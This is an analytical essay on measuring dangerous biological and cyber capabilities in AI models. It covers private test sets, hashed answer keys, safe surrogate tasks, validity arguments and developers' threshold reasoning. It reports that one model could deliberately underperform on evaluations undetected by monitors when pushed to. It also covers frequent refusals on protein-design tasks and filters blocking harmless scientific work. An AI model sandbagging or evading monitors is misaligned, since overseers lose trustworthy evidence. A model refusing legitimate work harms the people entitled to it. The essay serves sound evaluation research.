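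Even with the filter off, the model itself refused so often on most of ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks, that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. On one task, every run contained a refusal. SecureBio normally drops such runs to correct for refusals, which left nothing to score here, even though the model had often gone on to do much of the task.

Some testers get more complete access. NIST says that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes bioweapon planning trials in which participants had up to two days and a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The British proposal to authorise testing for child sexual abuse material would add legal permission to this kind of access.

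Vetted access takes expert time and creates a security risk, because anyone who stole a tester's login could use the unrestricted model. Testers also depend on the company's goodwill because, as the Associated Press points out, AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or dispense with their evaluations. A week of access may be enough to run a set of multiple-choice questions, but it is a short time to find out the best a model can do on long tasks.

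### Answer keys that outsiders can check but not read

A *hash function* turns a file into a short string of characters, called its digest. Changing even one letter of the file changes the digest, and in practice nobody can recover a long, unpredictable file from its digest.

The holder of a private test can use a cryptographic digest to prove that it didn't change the answers after seeing how a model did. Before testing, the holder publishes the digest of a file that contains every question and answer. Afterwards, an auditor with permission to see the file computes the digest again. If the two digests match, the file hasn't changed.

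This takes almost no effort, but if the holder publishes a separate digest for each answer, it should add a long, secret random string to each answer before computing the digest. Otherwise, for a four-option test, anyone could compute the digests of A, B, C and D and see which one matched.

Ali and colleagues used digests to lock their analysis plans rather than an answer key. They also linked the entries in their software's activity log so that changing one entry breaks every later link. They acknowledge that someone who controlled both the log and the program that checks it could rewrite entries and recompute the rest. To prevent that, a second party has to hold a copy of the latest digest. An answer key needs the same safeguard, because a holder who can quietly replace the published digest can also replace the answers.

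A matching digest can't show that the answers are correct or stop the model's developer from seeing the questions. Other methods may help keep the questions hidden from the developer. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

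### Choosing a safe surrogate

For tasks that are too dangerous to run even in a secure building, testers need a surrogate task that uses harmless materials or a simulated target. For example, Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in their laboratory trial, and testers can use a simulated company network in place of a real one.

A substitute task has to match the hazardous task on every feature that affects who succeeds. Other features may differ, and the one that makes the original task dangerous should differ if possible. The examples below are a synthesis, not a published standard.

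| Hazardous task | Should match | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on a virus | Techniques, order of steps, how easily people notice a mistake, how much published advice exists | Whether the virus can harm people |
| Breaking into a company's network | Software, weaknesses, how defenders respond | Who owns the machines and what data they hold |
| Persuading someone to do harm | How strongly the person resists at first, length of contact | The cause, as long as it is lawful |

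Evaluators can easily overlook how much advice has been published about a surrogate virus. Thousands of papers may describe how to grow a popular laboratory virus, and a model will probably have learned from many of them. If much less is public about the dangerous virus, a test using the popular one will overstate how helpful the model would be with the dangerous one. A more obscure harmless virus would then be a better choice.

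A proxy task also has to match the difficulty of the task it stands in for. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which some of the eight participants had Claude and the rest had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but the procedures were fairly basic and all the participants did surprisingly well, which left Claude little room to help.

Testers can check whether a feature affects success by running two harmless versions of the task that differ only in that feature, like the networks with and without active defenders described earlier. If the success rates differ, the surrogate needs to match the hazardous task on that feature.

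The scoring should also rest on evidence from outside the project. Ali and colleagues' software screens planned changes to human DNA, and one part identifies places where an insertion might cause cancer. They scored this part against cancer genes found in mouse experiments, using only genes missing from the source they had built it from. It scored 0.605 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is weak, but it is more believable than a high score on genes the software already listed.

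### A public test and a smaller private one

Running a private test on every model would be slow and expose the questions more often. A tester could instead run a large public set on every model and a smaller private set on some of them. In the example that follows, the sample size comes from a standard formula and the other numbers are invented.

If a model answers a proportion p of the private questions correctly, the number of questions needed for a margin of error m, with 95% confidence, is:

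n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating an accuracy near 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 questions (3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025). That is about three times the 122 that Li and colleagues withheld from WMDP. Writing 370 questions at WMDP's average cost would take about $20,000. A margin of ten points would require about 90 questions.

The five-point margin applies only to one model's total score. If the questions cover five topics equally, each topic has 74 questions and a margin of about 11 points. If the questions come in groups of five about the same experiment, a single error about the experiment may make several answers wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same group, 370 questions would give only as much information as about 205 independent ones, and the margin for the total would grow to nearly seven points.

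The two sets also need a common scale. If the tester gives the private set only to the strongest models, their high scores could make its questions look easy. To correct for this, the tester adds perhaps 40 harmless *anchor items* from the public set to the private one.

In item response theory, the zero point of the difficulty scale depends on which models took the test. Suppose the anchors, the questions shared by the public and private tests, have an average difficulty of 0.3 on the public scale but −0.7 on the private scale. Difficulties on the private scale are then 1.0 too low relative to the public scale, so sensitive questions that average 0.2 on the private scale average 1.2 on the public one. They are much harder than the anchors, although comparing the uncorrected 0.2 with the anchors' 0.3 would make them look slightly easier. With a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 1 on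 the public scale would correctly answer about 67% of questions at the anchors' average difficulty, but only about 45% at the sensitive questions' average difficulty.

Anchors also reveal differences in testing conditions. If a model gets 70% of them right in the public run and 85% in the private run, the sensitive content can't be the reason. The private run may have had fewer safeguards or better tools, and the tester should check for such differences before comparing the two total scores.

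This correction assumes that both sets measure the same ability, so it would be misleading for a model trained on filtered data. If the private set ranks models differently from the public set, the tester should report a separate score for each set.

The private test is therefore most needed for models whose public scores are least informative about the hazardous area, such as those with filtered training data or specialised training in biology. Testers should also include a few ordinary models chosen at random, to estimate how well public scores predict private ones in general.

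### Checking a test that nobody can see

Critics object that outsiders can't reproduce a private test or find its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this complaint about the US hacking benchmark, for which the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The article proposes using independent, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. Adding them would take time and money, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

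Independent reviewers can help by checking only a random sample of the questions. If they check the answers to 60 questions and find no errors, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 5%.

The holder can also publish statistics about the questions without revealing them. One is *discrimination*, the correlation between models' scores on one question and their scores on the rest of the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found a discrimination of 0.84 for one MMLU question, but values near or below zero for some of the possibly faulty questions mentioned earlier. A private test with many low-discrimination questions would deserve less trust.

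Statistics can show that a test has a problem without identifying the problem. The same paper examined a test of simple deduction in which models work out facts such as which animal a wolf is afraid of. The questions fell into groups according to their answers, with every "sheep" question in the same group. Models' scores seemed to depend partly on which animals they tended to pick. Someone had to look at the answers to discover this, so published statistics can't replace a reviewer with access to the questions and answers.

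Several organisations can also write separate tests from the same description of the ability. Suppose a model scores 62% and 60% on two of them but 45% on a third. With 370 questions in each test, chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap, so one of the tests probably has a fault or covers something different. Separate tests also limit the damage if one leaks. But they cost more, and writers working from the same description may all overlook the same topic.

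### Should testers release results for every question?

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that, where legal and ethical, testers should normally publish each question, the test conditions, and every model's response and score. To show that this is practical, the project built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Testers already have the responses when they finish an evaluation, so most of the extra work is checking and formatting them.

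The paper considers the objection that future models will train on published questions. It argues that its proposal is compatible with holding some questions back, giving access only to verified researchers, or releasing questions after a fixed delay. These measures address memorisation well, but a delay doesn't make hazardous material safe. A question about making a pathogen may be as useful to an attacker in five years as it is now, and a model's detailed answer could be more dangerous than the question.

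For hazardous tests, a sensible compromise is to publish a table with a row for each question, identified by a code and a broad topic, and a column for each model. Each cell would show whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly, refused or was blocked by a filter. Researchers could then calculate each question's difficulty and discrimination, look for groups of questions with similar results, and check whether refusals had distorted the totals. Verified reviewers could see the questions themselves.

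Publishing results carries some risk, because an attacker can learn which model has the most knowledge. The attacker could also learn something by trying several models, while a regulator or customer has no comparable way to check a secret safety claim. Anthropic supports publishing results from tests of dangerous capabilities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the government should publicly explain its decisions about AI testing.

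### Disclosing what reviewers removed

In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to acknowledge what they left out, but readers need more detail to judge whether an omission matters. The table below lists items drawn from the problems described so far, and no existing standard presents them in this form. The right-hand column applies them to WMDP's biology questions.

| What to disclose | WMDP biology |
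|---|---|
| How many questions reviewers removed and kept | 122 removed, 1,273 kept |
| Which topics lost questions | No breakdown of the 122 by topic |
| Who decided, and by what rule | Subject experts; one flag was enough |
| How the removed questions compare in difficulty | Similar scores, but from one or two small models |

Li and colleagues disclosed more than many test makers do, and the missing breakdown by topic would be the most useful addition.

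The report should also separate questions removed for being hazardous from those removed for legal reasons or because they were badly written. It should list separately any topics that the test's makers ruled out before anyone wrote a question, because the count of removals doesn't include them. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, banned virology, so it could have reported no removals under that ban even though it excluded the whole topic.

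To compare difficulty, test makers should report the average score of several named models on both sets, with margins of error, and repeat the comparison when stronger models appear.

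## Which claims about safety can the remaining scores support?

Even if a developer discloses every question it removed, readers may still not know what to conclude from the remaining scores. Suppose a model answers 40% of the retained biology questions correctly, and its developer announces that the model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon. That claim depends on several inferences from the score, and the developer may have evidence for only some of them.

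From the 1990s, the American measurement theorist Michael Kane urged test users to write such inferences down. To build a validity argument, they first state every step between the score and the decision they want to make, then look for evidence on each step.

Licensing drivers on the basis of a written test assumes that the examiner marks the answers correctly, that a candidate who passes will also do well on other questions from the same pool, that someone who knows the rules can drive safely, and that a safe driver should get a licence. Each assumption needs its own evidence. From a thousand more written questions, the examiner would learn a lot about what the candidate knows but very little about whether they can park.

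Kane held that an ambitious claim needs more evidence than a modest one. Confidence also falls quickly over a long chain of inference. If a developer is 90% confident in each of five steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, it should be only 59% confident in the conclusion.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the approach to three questions: what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. High accuracy in arithmetic, for example, supports using a model as a calculator but not calling it intelligent. The brief warns that even a respected benchmark can mislead, and that people often use GPQA's science questions to support inflated claims about reasoning. Safety claims are even harder to support, because they also depend on who will use the model and what they will try to do.

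### A ladder of claims

The table applies Kane's approach to a test that has lost its sensitive questions. The claims become more ambitious from top to bottom.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Performance: the model answers 80% of the retained questions correctly | A correct answer key, a margin of error, and a record of refusals and blocks |
| General ability: it knows the field well | Questions that cover the field, and similar results in other formats |
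| Hazardous knowledge: it knows the sensitive material too | Many models' scores on withheld questions, and tests on models with filtered training data |
| Practical hazardous capability: it can use that knowledge | Complete tasks with harmless surrogates |
| Uplift: it makes a particular kind of person more likely to succeed | A trial with a comparison group of similar people |
| Acceptable risk: the developer can release it | Estimates of how many people would try, how well safeguards would stop them, and how much harm could follow |

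Removing sensitive questions does not weaken the first claim and often has little effect on the second. It weakens the third most, because the removed questions were the best evidence for it. Private testing can supply some of that evidence, but the next two claims would still be uncertain, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed.

No test score can establish the last claim. Two regulators could agree about a model's uplift and the number of likely attackers and still disagree about whether to allow its release, because one will accept more risk than the other.

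Testers don't always have to start with a benchmark, because a good laboratory trial can demonstrate uplift even if nobody knows the model's benchmark score.

### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

A tester can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability by finding one essential part of the work that the model can't do. Showing that the model has the capability requires more evidence, because the tester has to show that it can do every part and join the parts together.

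In the earlier brewing example, a low score on questions about yeast rules out the whole task, because a model that knows nothing about yeast can't make beer without help. A low score on cider makes it less likely that the model can brew beer but doesn't rule it out, because the model could have learned from books that never mention cider. Even if the model scores well on both subjects, the tester still doesn't know whether it can put the steps in order.

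A component is essential only if the attacker can't get it elsewhere. An attacker who is already good at growing cells doesn't need a model to explain how, and an attacker with access to two models can ask the second about whatever the first doesn't know. A low score on a component may therefore rule out an attack by the model alone without ruling out uplift to a trained biologist.

For a low score to support a safety claim, the model must also have scored low because it lacks the knowledge being tested. Refusals, filters, poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance can also produce low scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a model released in September 2026, could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody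 asks it to. But it does weaken the evidence that a low score is genuine when those monitors detect no deliberate underperformance.

### Does a low WMDP score rule anything out?

Li and colleagues claim that models with low scores on WMDP "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This is reasonable for an ordinary model without tools. General ability seems to explain most of the differences between such models, and a model that fails questions on published virology probably won't know the more specialised material that reviewers withheld.

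The claim is weaker for models that developers have altered. A developer who adjusts an unlearning method until the score reaches 25% may have removed little beyond the knowledge the questions test. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), connects such problems with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scores on WMDP's withheld questions fell after unlearning, which is some reassurance about one method, but another might remove less. Further training can also undo the effect, as it did with circuit breaking.

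Specialised training can give a model a hazardous ability that barely raises its total score. Suppose a developer trains a small model on a hazardous topic covered by 50 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The model answers all 50 correctly and guesses the rest, so it scores about 28%. A tester who looked only at the total would conclude that the model knew almost nothing.

Tools also weaken the claim. WMDP's questions test what a model can recall or work out by itself, but an agent with software for analysing DNA sequences doesn't have to recall what the software can calculate. A better test of an agent would include the tools an attacker could give it.

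Web search is probably the biggest problem. Li and colleagues argue that publishing their questions about building a pathogen was safe partly because the questions mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. This is a good reason, but a model with a search engine could find the same information, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well once they had a relevant passage.

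An attacker could do the same searches without a model, so a model's success with a search engine isn't by itself evidence of uplift. The model would provide uplift if it found the information faster or helped a beginner understand it. Testers would have to measure those effects in people.

Li and colleagues' claim therefore holds best for an unaltered model that works without tools and scores close to chance on every topic. Leading models fail at least two of these conditions, because they score far above chance and people routinely use them with tools.

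### How much doubt a low score leaves

Suppose a regulator thinks, before any testing, that a model has a 20% chance of having some hazardous capability. The test gives a high or a low score. Its *sensitivity* is the share of capable models that get a high score, and its *specificity* is the share of incapable models that get a low one. The chance that a low scorer is capable is then:

P(capable | low) = p(1 − sensitivity) / [p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

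Here p is the 20% that the regulator started with. The table applies the formula to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 200 are capable. Specificity is 60% throughout.

| | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models with a low score | 10 | 80 |
| Incapable models with a low score | 480 | 480 |
| **Chance that a low scorer is capable** | **2%** | **14%** |
| Capable models with a high score | 190 | 120 |
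| Incapable models with a high score | 320 | 320 |
| **Chance that a high scorer is capable** | **37%** | **27%** |

The first column describes a test that covers the whole capability, so a low score is strong evidence that a model lacks hazardous capability. The second column describes a test that leaves out the hazardous part, so models that are strong mainly in that part get ordinary scores. A model with a low score on this second test still has a 14% chance of hazardous capability, seven times the chance in the first column.

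The regulator might not notice the change. The better test gives low scores to 490 of the 1,000 models, and the worse one gives them to 560. Either result would look normal to someone who didn't know which models were capable.

High scores are weak evidence of dangerous capability in both columns. Even on the better test, most high scorers know the retained material but can't use it to do anything dangerous.

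If sensitivity fell to 40%, the test would be useless because low scores would be equally common among capable and incapable models. After seeing a low score, the regulator would still think there was a 20% chance that the model was capable.

A second test helps only if it covers something that the first one missed. Suppose the model also gets a low score on another test with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity. If the two tests' errors are independent, the chance of hazardous capability falls from 14% to 10%. If both tests leave out the same material and every model gets the same result on both, the chance stays at 14%. Low scores on five benchmarks that all exclude virology may therefore provide little more evidence about virology than a low score on one.

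The starting estimate matters as well. A regulator might reasonably start at 50% if closely related models had already shown the capability. A low score would then lower the estimate to 8% with the better test and to 40% with the worse one.

Nobody knows the sensitivity of a real test of this kind. To estimate it, researchers would need direct measurements of hazardous capability for a group of models, and few exist. Developers can still state what sensitivity their conclusion requires, so that readers can judge whether that sensitivity is plausible.

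### How Anthropic argues about biology

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

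In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as having CB-1 capabilities but found doesn't reach CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026). It had reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026), also from September, shows in detail how the company reasons about these thresholds.

Three automated tests mattered for CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about designing how to acquire a pathogen, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts. On the third test, designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' checks, it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

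Anthropic doubts the scoring behind that last result, so it doesn't treat the result as a failure on an essential component, which would rule the capability out. The automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and the company plans to stop using the test. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the high scores prove the model has CB-1 capabilities. It says the question is difficult to settle with full confidence and applies the safeguards as a precaution.

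The reasoning on CB-2 is quite different. In one automated test, models received experimental scores for a set of RNA sequences, predicted the scores of others, and designed new sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same challenge to 57 skilled people. Mythos 5.1's average exceeded the 75th percentile of human results on design and the 90th on prediction. In another test, Mythos 5.1, working unaided, predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble properly better than a standard model trained on protein sequences did.

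Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. If that is right, low scores would have been strong evidence against CB-2. Mythos 5.1 scored well, so the tests couldn't rule CB-2 out, and Anthropic had to rely on what people found when they worked with the model.

Biology experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Their median rating was 2, which means the model saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, so nobody in either group gave it a 4. Reviewers reported that it rarely produced new ideas, presented overly optimistic plans until challenged, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

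These reasons to think the model can't replace a top specialist are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Three chemists' assessments ranged from "no useful information" to expert-level help, which shows how much the result depends on the reviewer, or perhaps on how the reviewer used the model. The red teams also worked mostly with an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. If so, the exercise understated what the final model can do, and the error favours the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

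One exercise points partly the other way. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic says the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, although specialists still noticed details that the model missed.

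This looks like evidence that a model can replace some specialist knowledge, which is close to what CB-2 describes. But five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it. Planning a defence is a proxy for designing a weapon, and nobody has shown how well performance on one predicts performance on the other.

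Anthropic disclosed more than many developers do, including the scoring rubric and the individual experts' ratings. Readers can follow the argument but can't check all of it. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods but gives no result comparing people with and without the model, and it redacted parts of the August risk report that the card refers to.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the evidence. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes how Anthropic revised CB-2. The earlier version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the new one requires a substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saves experts meaningful time seems closer to the earlier description, so the same ratings might have supported a different conclusion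 under the earlier wording.

### Conclusions that depend on other models

Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model it released in October 2026. It estimated that Haiku 5.5's ability to develop new biological weapons was well below that of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither of those models reaches CB-2, and Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 doesn't either.

The argument is sound if models differ mainly in one general ability, because a weaker model then can't have a capability that a stronger one lacks. It is less reliable if a model has an unusual strength. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on the part of the RNA test that involved predicting the properties of sequences. Anthropic also found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, which makes the conclusion more believable. Relying on this argument is a sensible way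 to save effort on a small model, provided that somebody looks for such exceptions.

The larger risk is that if Anthropic is wrong about the stronger models, it also loses its main reason for clearing the smaller one.

Reliance on human judgement is growing in other areas. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark reveals. But the sample was small, and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model.

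Ulurmak and Kurban accept a system card as an authoritative account of the tests a developer says it ran, but not as independent evidence that the developer's model is safer than another company's.

### How OpenAI argued about hacking

OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's cybersecurity capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

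On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. The statement cites internal evaluations and expert assessments but names no test and gives no score, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the doubt came from strong results or from weak tests. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

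OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) goes further and concludes that the model meets the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

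Neither test could support the conclusion. A perfect score doesn't measure how far the ability extends beyond the test. All 20 newer flaws were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, so results on them are weak evidence about other systems. With only 20 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% would be about 22 percentage points either way. Most importantly, both tests used flaws that somebody had already found, while the threshold concerns unknown ones.

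The expert-led assessments are much stronger evidence because Astra was working on real software, so its practical capability doesn't have to be inferred from a proxy. In them, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. It had also found and used two unknown flaws during the newer benchmark.

The evidence may fall a little short of the threshold's definition, which refers to "many" systems and to work without human intervention. The announcement describes attacks on one browser and one operating system in expert-led assessments. OpenAI didn't state there how many attempts the model needed or how much the experts guided it. This gap hardly matters for a decision about safeguards, because a model that can do this to two hardened systems can probably do it to others.

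Developers can show by direct test that a model has a hacking capability, but they can't run such a test for biological weapons. In biology, they can usually say only how strong the evidence for a capability is.

### What official texts ask for

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a validity argument. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to running evaluations with internal validity, meaning that flaws in the method don't bias the results, and external validity, meaning that the results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Their tests must also draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their tests underestimated the model.

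These requirements are sensible, but the code sets no numerical minimum for how well harmless proxy tasks must predict performance on hazardous ones. A company could satisfy the wording with a careful written explanation, without measuring that relationship.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US agency NIST asks organisations to document the risks they can't or won't measure, and the limits on applying their results beyond the test conditions. A developer who followed this advice would have to tell readers that a benchmark excludes, say, the release of a pathogen, which would be more useful than another benchmark score.

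The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a non-binding expert review, concludes that pre-release test results don't reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. This is a reason for developers to leave a wide safety margin, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be.

### Is "cannot rule out" a good enough reason for safeguards?

Developers now often add safeguards because they can't rule a capability out. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early example. The company could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections, known as ASL-3.

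The case for doing this is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose leaving a dangerous model without safeguards does 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones, and safeguards work perfectly. Safeguards are then worth having if the chance of hazardous capability is above about 5%. In the earlier example, the 2% chance left by the better test wouldn't justify them, but the 14% chance left by the worse test would. If the ratio were 100 instead of 20, even 2% would be enough. Developers don't know the exact ratio, but a pandemic would be so much worse than annoying some customers that a small probability can justify a lot of caution.

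In Astra's case, caution seems to have been right. OpenAI tightened its controls while it was still unsure whether the model had the capability, and within a month it had strong evidence that it did. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks working on a highly capable model under weaker security.

The later evidence on Opus 4 is less clear, because the laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 neither showed a large benefit to novices nor ruled one out. Anthropic didn't have those results when it made its decision, so they don't make the decision wrong.

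The main objection is that a bad test can rule out almost nothing. A developer whose tests miss half of the relevant material will remain uncertain however harmless its model is, so poor measurement automatically leads to more restrictions. These restrictions hinder legitimate users. Anthropic accepts that its filters will continue to block some harmless work, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow down some people who defend computer systems against attack. Refusing to help a biologist with a vaccine does real harm, even if that harm is much harder to count than an attack that never happens.

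Precaution can also reduce the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing that question when it already has the necessary protections in place. As a result, outsiders now can't use CB-1 status to distinguish a model that barely worries the company from one that would clearly help an attacker.

Requiring safeguards only after a developer has proved its model dangerous would be worse, because developers with the weakest tests would have the fewest obligations. A developer could also avoid restrictions by leaving the most hazardous questions out of its tests. When the potential harms are serious and irreversible, the burden of proof should fall on the developer who wants to remove a safeguard.

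Developers can still make the precaution less blunt. Anthropic applied broader biology restrictions to Mythos 5.1 than to Opus 5, although it judged that neither model had reached CB-2. But it lets vetted scientists apply for fewer restrictions. Before testing, a developer could also publish which results would lead it to relax a safeguard. If one of those results were a large laboratory trial ruling out a doubling of novices' success, the developer would have a reason to run that trial.
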